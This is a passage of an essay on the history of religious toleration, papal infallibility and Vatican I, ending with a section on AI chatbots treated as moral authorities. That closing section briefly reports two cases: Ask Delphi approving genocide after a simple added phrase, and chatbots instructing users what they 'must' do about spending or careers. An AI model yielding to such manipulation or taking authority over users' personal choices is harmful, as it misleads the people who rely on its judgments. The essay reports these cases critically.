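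Cavanaugh also argues that the growth of the state helped to cause the wars. Kings and emperors had been taking power from churches, nobles and towns since before the Reformation, and he draws on historians who explain much of the violence as local elites resisting them. A review of the book in The Other Journal takes his examples to show that religion could not have been the primary cause. But Cavanaugh himself denies that the wars were "really" about politics, because he thinks sixteenth-century people had no way of separating politics from religion. Where communion was the main symbol of belonging to a town, a quarrel about communion was also a quarrel about the town. He does not excuse the churches either. In a reply to a critic, quoted in Theopolis Institute's *Myth of Religious Violence*, he calls the wars a "signal failure of the church".

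The alliances show that religion was seldom anyone's only motive, but they don't show that it played no part. A ruler who cares about his religion may still accept help from heretics, especially if he is losing. Churchill had long opposed communism when he allied himself with Stalin in 1941, yet ideology still played a part in the war against Hitler.

Benedict (2016), in *Were the French Wars of Religion Really Wars of Religion?*, argues that Cavanaugh is also wrong about whether people at the time could distinguish religion from politics. By 1560 French documents routinely referred to "two religions" in the kingdom, and writers regularly separated matters of religion from matters of state. A Protestant treatise of 1573 contrasted wars for territory or honour with wars for religion. Twenty years later a Catholic nobleman explained that he had stopped fighting Henry IV once the king became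 a Catholic because the war would then have been one of state, ambition and usurpation, and no longer one of religion.

People at the time disagreed about whether religion or politics mattered more. Michel de l'Hospital, who had been chancellor when the first war broke out, blamed a faction at court that used piety as a pretext. Castellio, writing from Basel in 1562, rejected this view. When some Protestants said they had taken up arms only to defend a royal edict, he answered that the edict was itself about religion, as were the killings that had provoked them.

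Benedict provides good evidence for Castellio's view. France had eight civil wars between 1562 and 1598, and the terms on which Protestants could worship were central to the negotiations that ended each one. Court rivalry does not explain the sides well, because the Guise and Montmorency families, the main rivals of the 1550s, joined forces against the Protestants in 1562. The mix of religious and political motives varied from war to war. During the fifth, when Protestants had allied with discontented Catholic nobles, the Venetian ambassador reported that their manifestos hardly mentioned religion. Rulers could also hide a religious aim in public. Charles V announced in 1546 that he was punishing princes who had broken the peace, but wrote to his sister that he wanted to roll back Protestantism.

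Much depends on what counts as a religious war. The historian Konrad Repgen proposed using the term for any war that a ruler justified on religious grounds, whatever his private motives. This test is easy to apply, but it would exclude Charles's war of 1546. Harriet Rudolph tested that war and the Thirty Years' War against seven criteria. According to Papendorf's (2016) review of the volume containing her essay and Benedict's, she found that both wars could be analysed as religious wars, although only some of the criteria fitted.

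Religion was therefore a main cause of the French wars and one of several causes of the German ones. This is compatible with Cavanaugh's claim about the state, since a crown's ambition and hatred of heresy may together cause a war. But his claim fits the beginning of the French wars poorly. In January 1562 the crown granted Protestants freedom of worship, hoping to calm the country. Leading Catholics were furious, the Duke of Guise's men killed Protestants at Vassy, and the first war began that spring. This sequence also fits the familiar story poorly, since toleration came before the war and helped to start it.

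### Toleration without the lesson

Poland had not fought a war of religion when its nobles agreed on toleration. King Sigismund II Augustus died without an heir in July 1572, a few weeks before the St Bartholomew's Day massacre in Paris. The following January the nobility met in Warsaw to arrange the election of a successor. On 28 January 1573 Catholic, Lutheran, Calvinist and other nobles signed the Warsaw Confederation. They promised to keep the peace with one another despite their religious differences, to shed no blood over faith or a change of church, and not to punish each other on these grounds by confiscation, loss of honour, prison or exile. They also promised not to help any official who tried to do so. Almost all the Catholic bishops refused to sign.

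The nobles then elected Henry of Valois, a brother of the French king who was widely believed to share the guilt for the massacre, and required him to swear to uphold the agreement. The agreement came nearly a century before Spinoza's *Treatise*. Castellio had already written, but the Confederation contains none of his arguments about doubt. Its signatories gave the practical reason that they wanted to avoid the strife they could see in other kingdoms.

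The Polish case lends the familiar story some support, since the Poles had learned from other people's wars. But the French had seen the same wars and kept fighting, with pauses, until 1598. In 1573 the Polish nobles had no king, and no party was strong enough to be sure of winning, so a truce suited all of them. It protected others much less. One clause preserved lords' authority over their subjects, and historians disagree about whether that included their peasants' religion. The agreement weakened as the Catholic side grew stronger. In 1658 parliament ordered the Socinians to convert or leave, and in 1668 it made abandoning the Catholic Church punishable by exile.

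Ordinary people also made their own arrangements for living with religious differences. In *Divided by Faith* (2007), the historian Benjamin Kaplan treats toleration as something people practised, often grudgingly, whether or not they believed in it. In Biberach, in southern Germany, Catholics and Lutherans used the same parish church at different hours. Protestants in Vienna walked out of the city on Sundays to hear sermons on a nobleman's estate at Hernals. In Amsterdam, where public Catholic worship was illegal, a merchant named Jan Hartman built a church in the attics of his canal house in the early 1660s. His neighbours knew that people gathered there to worship. Kaplan argues that because such a church had no tower or street door, everyone could behave as if the city still had one public religion.

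These arrangements depended on minorities staying out of sight. In 1606 the Catholics of Donauwörth, a mainly Lutheran town on the Danube, marched through the streets with banners, and a Protestant crowd attacked them. The emperor outlawed the town, the Duke of Bavaria occupied it, and the affair helped push Protestant princes into the alliance that later went to war. The crowd attacked because the Catholics had stopped hiding their worship, not because either side had changed its doctrine.

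Alexandra Walsham, in *Charitable Hatred* (2006), found a similar pattern in England. Villagers who heard every Sunday that popery was the work of Antichrist still lent tools to Catholic neighbours and warned them of searches. The same villagers could turn on those neighbours when rumours spread of a plot or a Spanish fleet. Her title refers to Augustine's idea that punishing a person in error can be an act of love. She argues that tolerance and persecution reinforced each other, so that legal protection could make a minority more visible and more hated. In 1710, twenty-one years after the Toleration Act, London crowds wrecked six dissenting chapels.

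Suffering did not reliably make people tolerant either. *On Liberalism, Liberty of Conscience, and Toleration* (Hutchinson and Stanton, 2022) describes how the English Presbyterians tried in the 1640s to impose their own church by threats of prison and death. When the restored Church of England turned penal laws on them after 1660, they pleaded for accommodation, and their opponents quickly pointed out how they had behaved in power. Switzerland also had religious wars, but its treaties tended to hold. According to Papendorf, Thomas Lau, in the same volume, attributes this to valuable resources that the cantons could exploit only together.

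### What the philosophers contributed

The third claim is usually about Locke. Hutchinson and Stanton trace it to eighteenth- and nineteenth-century writers who credited him with the ideas behind the revolution of 1688 and the liberty that came with it. Quoting Walsham, they object to the story that "the progressive thought of learned elites" overcame a popular instinct to persecute. The evidence from Biberach and Amsterdam counts against that story, because tradesmen there were coexisting while many learned people still defended persecution.

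The chronology is also evidence against it, since Locke's *Letter* appeared, in Latin, only a month before the Toleration Act became law. The Act did not follow his principles either. Dissenting ministers had to subscribe to some of the Church of England's articles, and dissenters could meet only in registered buildings with the doors unlocked. Still, about half a million people gained legal protection, though Catholics did not. Bishop Gilbert Burnet thought that King William supported the measure because he believed conscience was God's province and because he had seen toleration work as a way of governing in Holland. If Burnet was right, an idea about conscience did help produce the Act, but William did not need to get it from Locke.

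Arguments for liberty of conscience had been in print in English since at least 1644, when Roger Williams and the future Leveller William Walwyn published theirs, but persecution continued for another forty-five years. Locke's book had its clearest political effect much later, when Dissenters used him as an authority in the campaign that opened public office to them in 1828. There is stronger evidence that philosophers helped to widen toleration and make it a matter of principle than that they started it.

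### Who made the peace

No liberal state existed when an emperor and his princes made the Peace of Augsburg in 1555, when a king granted the Edict of Nantes in 1598, or when diplomats who mostly served monarchs negotiated the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. The Westphalia settlement used a date to decide who held church property, and left the Empire still without a recognized method for deciding which church was right. Churches and their property were to go back, with some exceptions, to whoever had held them on 1 January 1624, and subjects who had worshipped publicly in that year could continue to do so. When the imperial assembly disagreed about religion, Catholics and Protestants would meet separately and had to negotiate a settlement, so that neither could outvote the other.

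The economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama offer an explanation of why rulers went further and stopped enforcing belief at all. They begin *Persecution and Toleration* (2019) with the weakness of medieval governments. A king with few officials could not tax or judge everyone by the same rules, so he relied on what they call *identity rules*, which treat people differently according to the group they belong to. He might, for example, license Jews to lend at interest and take a large share of the profits. He also relied on the Church to tell his subjects that God wanted them to obey him, and in return he punished its enemies. Such a ruler tolerated minorities only as long as he profited from doing so.

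The Reformation made it riskier for rulers to hunt heretics in return for the church's endorsement, because a king who enforced one religion might now have to fight a large part of his own population. Over the same centuries, states built tax offices and courts that could apply general rules to everyone. A government that could raise money and keep order through these institutions had less need of the church's endorsement, and so less reason to persecute heretics, even if its ruler was no more broad-minded than before.

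Some of their evidence comes from a study they wrote with Robert Warren Anderson, which covers 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. Persecutions were more likely after cold growing seasons, when harvests tended to suffer, and the effect was strongest where states were weak. This suggests that strong governments protected minorities from their neighbours' anger in bad years. The study is less informative about governments that did the persecuting themselves.

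Louis XIV is the obvious difficulty for the claim that stronger states became more tolerant. His government raised more money and commanded more soldiers than any previous French government, and he used that power to destroy the toleration his grandfather had granted. Poland, where the crown was weak, had been among the most tolerant countries in Europe. Johnson and Koyama can reply that Louis still governed through privileges for nobles, provinces and guilds, and that Polish toleration was conditional and did not last. Both replies are fair, but they make toleration depend less on how strong a state is than on whether it treats people alike, which is already part of the way to tolerating them.

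Their account is more compatible with Cavanaugh's than either is with the familiar story. Rulers who were building states fought over who would control the churches, and later rulers, whose states were already built, could safely care less about that control. Antognazza, in *Truth and Toleration in Early Modern Thought*, warns against relying on rulers. Arminius and Grotius both gave the magistrate final authority over religion, expecting him to protect dissenters, but the Dutch magistrates suppressed their party.

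### From creeds to morals

Even if all four claims were true, they would explain only the toleration of creeds and forms of worship. Modern liberals usually want the state to be neutral between rival views of how to live as well. The early writers did not argue for that, because they thought everyone could know what morality requires. Castellio believed God had written it in every heart, Spinoza that reason discloses it, and Locke that it could in principle be demonstrated. This belief was important to their arguments because it meant a magistrate could stop enforcing the doctrine of the Trinity and still punish theft and perjury with a clear conscience. Catholics, Calvinists and Jews all agreed that these were wrong.

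Rawls recognized that Hume and Kant had tried to show that any conscientious person could have moral knowledge without a church, but he would not build a state on their theories either. He called a religion or philosophy that covers most of what matters in life a *comprehensive doctrine*, and he put Kant's and Mill's moral philosophies in the same class as Catholicism. In a passage that Beiner quotes, he argued that a society could stay united on any one of these doctrines only by "the oppressive use of state power". He therefore thought that the Inquisition was no accident and that a society united on Kant's philosophy would need something like it.

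He rested this on what he called the *burdens of judgment*, the reasons why sincere and intelligent people go on disagreeing when they think freely. He listed six:

1. The evidence is often conflicting and hard to assess.
2. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently.
3. All concepts are vague to some degree and run into hard cases.
4. The way people weigh evidence and values depends on the whole course of their lives, and no two lives are the same.
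5. There are often moral considerations of different kinds on both sides of a question, which makes an overall verdict difficult.
6. No society has room for every value, so people must choose between things they have good reason to cherish.

Rawls deliberately left prejudice, self-interest and stupidity out of the burdens of judgment. They cause plenty of disagreement, but he wanted to explain the disagreement that would remain without them. His answer to the charge of obstinacy, which Aquinas brought against heretics and Proast against dissenters, is that a person may consider a question carefully and still reject the right answer without being at fault. A Calvinist who thinks that sin darkens the mind will dispute this, so the burdens of judgment are not neutral between religions, although Rawls hoped his theory would be.

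Only the first of Rawls's sources of reasonable disagreement is mainly about evidence, and none mentions God, so his account applies to moral disagreements as well as religious ones. Two doctors may agree on every fact about a dying patient and differ over whether to prolong her life, because they weigh suffering and survival differently. Rawls thought that if such disagreement is a good reason not to force one church on everyone, it is also a good reason not to base the law on one complete moral philosophy. He concluded that when citizens decide basic political questions, they should rely on reasons that others could accept as free and equal citizens. In a later essay, *Public Reason Revisited*, he accepts that people who want politics to follow the whole truth as they see it will reject this.

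Critics have objected that doubts about religion do not transfer to justice. Creeds were open to doubt partly because they rested on revelations nobody could repeat and made promises about an afterlife nobody could inspect, whereas disputes about wages or prisons involve neither. Extending the doubts to justice also raises the difficulty that Castellio's argument met over slavery, since a state cannot leave questions of justice to each family as it can baptism.

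Other critics think the burdens of judgment, such as conflicting evidence, vague concepts and different life experiences, affect opinions about justice as much as opinions about the good life. If these burdens mean the state may not act on a contested religion, they seem to mean it also may not act on a contested theory of justice, including Rawls's own.

The American philosopher Michael Sandel pressed this point in a 1994 review of *Political Liberalism*, using the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas argued that Americans would never agree about the morality of slavery, so the national government should take no position and let each territory vote. His position looks uncomfortably like Rawls's advice. Lincoln answered that neutrality made sense only if slavery was not the great wrong its opponents said it was.

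Rawls answered that slavery denies some people the status of free and equal citizens, which his theory assumes they have. A person can see this conflict without relying on Kant or the Bible. But in 1858 the Constitution required the return of fugitive slaves, so an American looking for shared political ideas would have found support for both sides. The equality of all citizens was then a disputed moral claim that Lincoln had to defend as true, and Rawls can treat it as common ground because the people who believed it won.

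The argument for religious toleration therefore extends only partly to morals. The burdens of judgment are a good reason for a government not to punish people for their ideas of a good life, since mistakes about this mainly harm the people who make them. But a government cannot work out what justice requires from the burdens of judgment. Rawls derives that from a commitment to free and equal citizenship, which is one moral view among others. Beiner thinks Rawls should simply have defended this commitment as a moral view.

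### If the history is wrong

Rawls also used the wars as a warning. Asked in an interview how the many religions of the United States could get along, he said that the usual way was to fight it out, as in sixteenth-century France, and that he could see no alternative except public reason. Beiner calls this a "rhetorical sledgehammer". He points out that philosophers have pursued the whole truth for centuries without wanting the police to enforce it. The French fought over who could worship where and who would be king, and the crown was too weak to keep order. It does not follow that a Marxist or an environmentalist who brings a complete view of life into an election is leading the country toward civil war.

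Other parts of his case depend less on history. Rawls wanted to show that people who disagree about salvation can share a state, and one lasting example is enough to show that, whatever produced it. Hartman's attic church is some evidence that they can live on the same street even under laws that are far from liberal. Shklar's argument depends only on the cruelty of the wars, and what the Lutheran armies did is no less appalling because Richelieu paid them for reasons of state.

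The early modern arguments for toleration are the least dependent on the claim that the wars of religion produced it. Why people accepted a conclusion does not determine whether it follows from its premises. If kings stopped burning heretics because it had become too expensive, Castellio was still right that a court can make a mistake it cannot undo. Locke's example of two churches in Constantinople does not involve a war between them. Bayle's argument that every church would use a right to persecute granted to the true one requires only rival churches that each believe themselves true, and Europe had those when Luther burned the pope's bull in 1520, before anyone had raised an army over the dispute.

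## Papal infallibility as a limited claim to moral truth

When Luther burned the papal bull in 1520, Catholics had not agreed whether a pope could be wrong about doctrine. Respectable theologians argued both sides until just before 1870, as Himmelfarb (1952) notes in *The Vatican Council*. In 1870 the First Vatican Council, an assembly of Catholic bishops in Rome, declared that a pope could not be wrong about doctrine under certain conditions. The bishops claimed privileged access for him, since they held that God protects some of his rulings from error. But they also specified when that protection applies, which Jan Matthys never did for his prophecies.

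### Five conditions

The definition stands in chapter 4 of a document called *Pastor aeternus*, printed in EWTN's *Vatican I's Dogmatic Constitution Pastor aeternus, on the Church of Christ*. It makes the pope infallible when he speaks *ex cathedra*, Latin for "from the chair", and explains the phrase by five conditions:

1. The pope himself gives the ruling.
2. He acts as shepherd and teacher of all Christians, using his supreme authority.
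3. The ruling is a doctrine about faith or morals.
4. The whole Church must hold it.
5. He *defines* the doctrine, which means that he intends to settle the question for good.

In the 1330s Pope John XXII preached that the souls of the saints would not see God face to face until the Last Judgement. Theologians protested, he withdrew the opinion on his deathbed, and his successor defined the opposite. His sermons do not contradict papal infallibility under the rules of 1870, because he was giving his own opinion and did not impose it on anybody. An order to a single diocese fails the fourth condition, and a letter that leaves a question open fails the fifth.

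Bishop Vincent Gasser, who explained the text to the council on behalf of the committee on doctrine, said that the third condition covers only what God has revealed and what the Church needs in order to defend or explain revelation. Sullivan (1993), in *The "Secondary Object" of Infallibility*, concludes that a pope cannot infallibly settle every moral question. An earlier draft would have limited papal infallibility to revealed truths, but Archbishop Manning of Westminster and others insisted on looser wording.

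Infallibility does not depend on the pope's character. Alexander VI, who fathered several children as a cardinal, was infallible on the same terms as popes who were saints. According to *Pastor aeternus*, the Holy Spirit helps popes guard the teaching of the apostles but does not reveal new doctrine to them. Theologians call this help *assistance*, as distinct from the *inspiration* they attribute to the biblical writers. It only prevents a pope from defining something false. He still has to study the question like anyone else, according to a passage quoted in Patheos' *The Politics of Infallibility at Vatican I (Part 6)*.

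Most papal teaching meets none of these standards, and popes do not claim that it does. Canon 752 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* still requires Catholics to give "a religious submission of the intellect and will" to what the pope teaches on faith or morals, even when he does not intend to settle the matter. Nearly everything popes have told Catholics about how to live is teaching of this kind, so it could be mistaken.

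### The votes of July 1870

About a fifth of the bishops opposed the definition. According to New Advent, most of them worried about its timing because they expected it to drive away wavering Catholics and provoke governments. Some had historical objections. Karl Joseph von Hefele, the bishop of Rottenburg and a leading historian of church councils, pointed to Pope Honorius I, whom a council had posthumously condemned as a heretic in 681.

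Defenders answered that Honorius had written letters that did not define any doctrine. This answer is legitimate under the five conditions, but if defenders may look back over papal mistakes and find a condition that each one failed to meet, no mistake can ever count against the doctrine. The answer is convincing only where a reader could have seen that the condition was unmet before anyone knew the ruling was wrong.

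The council held a trial vote on 13 July. Of the 601 bishops present, 451 voted yes, 88 no and 62 yes with reservations. More than 80 others stayed away although they were in or near Rome, according to CCEL's *The Vatican Decrees, Continued. The Infallibility Decree*, a hostile Protestant account. That evening six opponents asked Pius IX to restrict his infallibility to decisions that rested on the testimony of the churches. Three days later the majority instead added that papal definitions are final in themselves, "and not by the consent of the Church".

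Fifty-six opponents then wrote to the pope that they still disagreed but could not bring themselves to vote no in his presence, and they left Rome with some sixty others. On 18 July the remaining bishops passed the text by 533 votes to 2, and both dissenters accepted it immediately. A thunderstorm broke over St Peter's during the roll call. John T. Ford (1979) recounts in *Infallibility*, a review of later studies, that supporters could take the storm as a sign of God's approval and opponents as a sign of his anger.

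All the opposing bishops eventually submitted. Hefele held out until April 1871, then explained that the peace and unity of the Church were worth heavy personal sacrifices, without saying that he had found an answer about Honorius.

### What popes have defined

Theologians generally agree that two definitions meet the conditions for infallibility. In 1854 Pius IX defined that Mary was free of original sin from her conception, and in 1950 Pius XII defined that God took her body and soul into heaven. *Primacy and infallibility* (Centofanti, 2020) reports that John Paul II gave both as examples in 1993. Catholic Answers' *Infallibility 101* points out that only one sentence in each document is infallible. Some theologians add a few older rulings, such as the one that corrected John XXII.

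None of these settles a moral question. The council claimed infallibility about "faith or morals", but no pope has yet made a moral pronouncement that theologians generally recognize as infallible. A few theologians have argued that Pius XI's condemnation of contraception in 1930 was infallible. Sullivan mentions a book of almost a thousand pages by Ermenegildo Lio, who thought that Pius XI and Paul VI had both made such pronouncements. Living Tradition, a theological journal, reports that other theologians virtually ignored the book.

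Canon 749 §3 helps limit claims of infallibility. Under this rule, no doctrine counts as infallibly defined "unless this is manifestly evident", which puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a doctrine has been so defined.

A sceptic can apply this rule as well as a believer. Anyone who reads Latin can confirm that Pius XII wrote "we declare and define" in 1950 and addressed the whole Church. This shows that he made a definition, but meeting all five conditions is not evidence of what happened to Mary's body, which nobody outside the Church can check.

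### Gladstone's charge and Newman's toast

Former British prime minister William Gladstone attacked the council in a November 1874 pamphlet, *The Vatican Decrees in Their Bearing on Civil Allegiance*. He charged that nobody could now become a Catholic "without renouncing his moral and mental freedom" and putting his civil loyalty at another man's mercy. Locke had raised the same worry about the loyalty of people subject to a foreign prince. Gladstone relied heavily on the third chapter of *Pastor aeternus*, which requires Catholics to obey the pope in the discipline and government of the Church as well as in faith and morals. The five conditions for infallibility do not answer his objection, because a papal command can be binding without being infallible.

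John Henry Newman, England's best-known convert to Catholicism, replied in January 1875 with *A Letter to the Duke of Norfolk*. He had dreaded the definition himself, and in 1870 he had written privately to his bishop that he was praying to the saints to avert a "great calamity". In the part of the *Letter* on the council, reproduced by Newman Reader, he argued that the Church had always tried to keep down the number of propositions it required people to accept absolutely. His reply about conscience runs roughly as follows:

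1. The pope is infallible only about general doctrines.
2. Conscience judges what a particular person should do here and now.
3. So an infallible ruling can never collide with a judgement of conscience.
4. A papal order can collide with one, but orders are not infallible.
5. Someone who, after serious thought and prayer, still believes that obeying an order would be a sin must disobey it.

Newman wrote that if the pope ordered parishes to hold lotteries, a priest who sincerely thought lotteries immoral would sin by obeying, even if he was wrong about them. Newman thus gave authority even to an *erring conscience*, a sincere but mistaken moral judgement. If he had to propose a toast after dinner, he wrote, he would drink "to Conscience first, and to the Pope afterwards". But he thought the presumption should favour the pope, and he insisted that conscience meant a duty to God and not a right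 to please oneself.

Newman's argument answers Gladstone well about papal orders but less well about doctrine, because its second step treats general rules and particular acts as more separate than they are in morality. If a pope defined that all lotteries are immoral, the ruling would cover the particular act of a priest who was about to hold one and thought it harmless. Newman could overlook this because no pope had defined a moral rule of that kind.

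### Contraception and the bishops of the world

In 1968, Paul VI condemned artificial contraception in *Humanae vitae*, a letter to the Church. The official who presented it to the press said it was not an ex cathedra ruling, and Komonchak (1978), in *Humanae Vitae and Its Reception*, found very few people who claimed that the letter itself was infallible. Catholics who disagreed with it therefore assumed the teaching could change.

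Ford and Grisez (1978), in *Contraception and the Infallibility of the Ordinary Magisterium*, argued that they had overlooked another route. In section 25 of *Lumen gentium* (1964), the Second Vatican Council had declared that bishops scattered across the world also teach infallibly if they remain united with one another and the pope, teach with authority on faith or morals, agree on one judgement, and present it as one that Catholics must hold definitively. Ford and Grisez reasoned as follows:

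1. Until 1962 Catholic bishops everywhere taught that contraception is gravely wrong.
2. They taught it as certain, as something they had received and had to hand on, and as something no Catholic was free to reject.
3. To teach in that way is to present a judgement as one to be held definitively.
4. So the bishops taught it infallibly, and later disagreement cannot undo what they did.

They did not require every bishop to have agreed. Some fourth-century bishops denied that Christ was fully divine, but Catholics still say that the bishops as a body taught his full divinity before the Council of Nicaea defined it.

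Sullivan objected to the argument on three grounds. First, he doubted that contraception was a subject on which the church could teach infallibly, since few biblical scholars still found a condemnation of it in scripture and Paul VI had not claimed to find one. Ford and Grisez had inferred, largely from the way the bishops taught the doctrine, that it must be connected with revelation. Sullivan replied that this made the limit on subject matter useless, because anything the authorities taught firmly enough would fall within it. Second, he thought that bishops call every grave sin certainly wrong, so by Ford and Grisez's standard they could hardly condemn anything without settling the question permanently. Third, he applied canon 749's requirement that infallibility be clearly established to this kind of teaching as well as to definitions. He held that the requirement was not met, because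 theologians disagreed about whether the bishops had taught the doctrine infallibly.

Grisez (1994), in *The Ordinary Magisterium's Infallibility*, replied that Pius XII had reasoned in the same way in 1950, when he inferred from the Church's long belief in the Assumption that it was revealed. On the second point, he said that one bishop's certainty does not settle a question, because the bishops have to agree. On the third, he read the canon as concerning whether a ruling's wording makes its status plain, and he denied that a lack of agreement among theologians is an argument against anything. Sullivan (1994), in *Reply to Germain Grisez*, cited a dictionary that defines the Latin verb as "settled, established, undisputed".

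Sullivan's argument about limits is stronger. A limit that stops applying whenever the authority speaks firmly may still influence a conscientious pope, but it gives nobody else grounds for saying that he has gone too far. Grisez is right that a majority of theologians can be wrong. He conceded that most Catholics could not be expected to see that the teaching was infallible and so owed it only the lesser submission, but he did not think this left them free to dissent.

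The two men accepted the same councils and canon law but disagreed about whether the question was open. Chillingworth had objected that an infallible guide is useless without an infallible way to recognize it, and believers face the same difficulty in identifying which of the guide's rulings are infallible.

Popes have since relied on this route. *The Ordinary Universal Magisterium* (Gaillardetz, 2002) describes how John Paul II cited the common teaching of the bishops in 1995 when he condemned the killing of the innocent, abortion and euthanasia. In a 1998 commentary, two senior Vatican officials added prostitution and fornication to the list of settled matters. The Vatican therefore does claim to teach infallibly on morals, although no pope has clearly defined a moral rule ex cathedra.

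### Küng's objection

The Swiss theologian Hans Küng had already agreed, in *Infallible?* (1970), that the bishops met the conditions of *Lumen gentium* on contraception. But he was convinced that the teaching was wrong, so he concluded that the Church's teaching was not infallible. Ford and Grisez accepted that the conditions were met and concluded that the teaching was true. Sullivan avoided the choice by denying that the conditions were met. These positions cannot be decided between by logic alone. Whether someone has reason to follow Küng or Grisez depends on whether they are surer that contraception can be right or that bishops cannot err.

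Küng also argued that the New Testament promises only that the Church will never fall away from the truth altogether, which is compatible with particular mistakes. John T. Ford reports that many reviewers shared Küng's wish to re-examine the doctrine but thought he read scripture too narrowly, and that the errors he listed did not involve exercises of infallibility. Defenders had made this second objection about Honorius. The Vatican withdrew Küng's licence to teach as a Catholic theologian in 1979.

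Most of the commission that advised Paul VI had favoured allowing contraception. A minority warned him that allowing it would mean admitting that the Holy Spirit had been on the side of the Protestants in 1930, when Anglican bishops accepted contraception and Pius XI rejected it. If the Church cannot reverse a teaching, later popes avoid contradicting earlier ones, but they also cannot correct the teaching if it is mistaken.

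### A pope who did not want to be infallible

In 1279 Pope Nicholas III ruled that it was holy to give up all property, as the Franciscan friars did, and that Christ had taught this by word and example. Soon afterwards the Franciscan Peter Olivi argued that a pope could not err in such rulings. In *Origins of Papal Infallibility* (1972), the historian Brian Tierney interprets Olivi as wanting to prevent a later pope from overturning Nicholas's ruling. According to Tierney, John XXII objected to such a restraint in the fourteenth century.

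In the 1320s John XXII set out to revoke a predecessor's decision. When his Franciscan opponents answered that a pope could not revoke what a predecessor had settled, he condemned this principle in 1324 as the work of the devil, the father of lies. Tierney concluded that infallibility began as a limit on popes, and that John resisted it because it would have bound him to his predecessors' decisions.

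Other historians dispute this. James Heft, in *John XXII and Papal Teaching Authority* (1986), argued that John was defending his right to change earlier laws about property and did not reject infallibility in matters of faith. Even on that reading, John saw that an unchangeable ruling takes power away from the next pope.

The bishops of Germany made a similar point in 1875 in reply to Chancellor Bismarck's claim that the council had made the pope an absolute monarch. They said that he was subject to divine law and could not alter the constitution that Christ had given the Church, as Catholic News Agency's *What Vatican I was all about* recounts. These limits restrain a pope who believes in them. They also make him more predictable, since Catholics can expect him to uphold what earlier popes have defined. A Lutheran can expect the same without having any more reason to think the definitions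 are true.

### From the Syllabus to religious liberty

Pius IX had opposed religious liberty before the council met. His *Syllabus of Errors* (1864) lists eighty propositions he had condemned, including that everyone is free to profess the religion that reason leads him to think true, and that the Church has no power to use force. He also condemned the view that some Catholic countries had been wise to let immigrants worship publicly in their own way.

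On 7 December 1965 the Second Vatican Council adopted *Dignitatis humanae*, its declaration on religious liberty, by 2,308 votes to 70. The bishops declared that nobody may force people to act against their religious beliefs or, within the limits of public order, stop them from acting on those beliefs in private or in public. They based this right on the dignity of the human person and extended it to people who do not seek the truth.

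The bishops kept their claim to possess the truth. The same declaration states that the one true religion subsists in the Catholic Church and that everyone has a duty to seek it. The bishops thus kept the first two premises of the case for compulsion and rejected the fifth, that whoever knows the truth and holds power may use force for it. Canon 748 now forbids coercing anyone into the Catholic faith against their conscience. Aquinas, who also opposed forcing Jews and pagans to believe, could have accepted that canon but not the declaration, which also protects Catholics who leave.

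Some Catholics think the council contradicted earlier popes. Lucien (1984) makes this charge in *L'Infaillibilité du Magistère Ordinaire et Universel de L'Église*, a study of the infallibility of bishops' ordinary teaching. John Courtney Murray, the American Jesuit who helped to draft the declaration, called the change a development of doctrine. He thought nineteenth-century popes had been attacking governments that claimed authority over the Church, not religious liberty as the council understood it. This interpretation explains some of the *Syllabus* better than it explains the condemnation about immigrants, and Murray himself said theologians still had to explain how the Church had moved from the *Syllabus* to the declaration.

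The British philosopher Thomas Pink argues for a third reading, in which states never had their own authority to punish heretics and did so only as agents of the Church. On his view, the council ended the states' authorization to act for the Church but left the Church's own authority over the baptized intact. This reading removes the contradiction, but it also preserves Aquinas's claim that the Church may hold heretics to a promise made at baptism. Most readers of the declaration believe the council abandoned that claim.

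The rules about infallibility make it easier for the Church to change its mind here, because few theologians think that Pius IX was speaking ex cathedra in the *Syllabus*. The bishops' shared teaching is a greater obstacle. For over a thousand years bishops taught that Christian rulers might punish heretics, and by Ford and Grisez's reasoning such long agreement might have made that teaching infallible too. Ford and Grisez could answer that the bishops permitted the practice without requiring Catholics to believe in it. But in the bull of 1520 Leo X condemned Luther's statement that burning heretics is against the will of the Spirit. It was one of forty-one statements that Leo condemned together as variously heretical, false, scandalous or offensive, without specifying which description fitted which. Under canon 749 that is probably too vague to count as a definition.

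## AI systems treated as moral authorities

The Catholic Church has published the conditions under which a pope's ruling permanently settles a question. No comparable rule exists for the moral answers of AI chatbots, which use language models trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband has to decide for herself how much weight to give its answer.

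A user might treat a chatbot as an *adviser*, whose opinion she can weigh or ignore, like a friend's. She might treat it as an *expert* and accept its answer instead of working the question out, as a patient accepts a radiologist's reading of a scan. Or she might treat it as an *authority*, whose verdict she must act on even if she thinks it wrong, as the loser of a lawsuit must obey the court's ruling.

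A person who habitually accepts a chatbot's answers without checking them can come to treat it as an expert, even if nobody intended this. People who distrust the chatbot can come under its authority only if someone with power enforces its answers.

About one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center figures reported in *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026). The figures do not show what people do with the advice. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied users handing over their judgment on personal questions to chatbots. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, this became more common between 2023 and 2026, and younger users did it more. The study also analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories. These people often had not realized that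 they were using chatbots in this way, and were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis.

Some users go further and behave as if a chatbot has authority over them, although they can end the conversation at any time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes long exchanges in which a chatbot's replies included judgments of a user's spending, dating or career and instructions on what the user "must" do. Users asked "is this okay" and answered "I'll do it".

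### Ask Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, encountered this problem in 2021 with Ask Delphi, a website that its makers did not intend as an adviser. The site returned a moral judgment on any situation a visitor typed in. The institute's newsletter gives the example of mowing the lawn at 3am (AI2, 2021). Ask Delphi went online on 14 October and received three million queries within a few weeks.

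GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* describes a language model that researchers trained on 1.7 million examples of ordinary people's moral judgments, which paid online workers had written and checked. The model could take account of context. It rated ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, but as justifiable during a meeting. Its answers matched human judgments 92.1 per cent of the time in the laboratory and a little over 80 per cent outside it. It rated genocide as wrong, but changed its rating to okay when users added "if it makes everybody happy?"

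The accuracy figures measure agreement with the people who supplied and graded the judgments. GeekWire notes that the answers leaned towards the views of American lay workers. A similar system trained on the opinions of Calvin, Beza and Melanchthon would have produced answers approving the burning of Servetus, and it could have scored very high on accuracy by the same measure.

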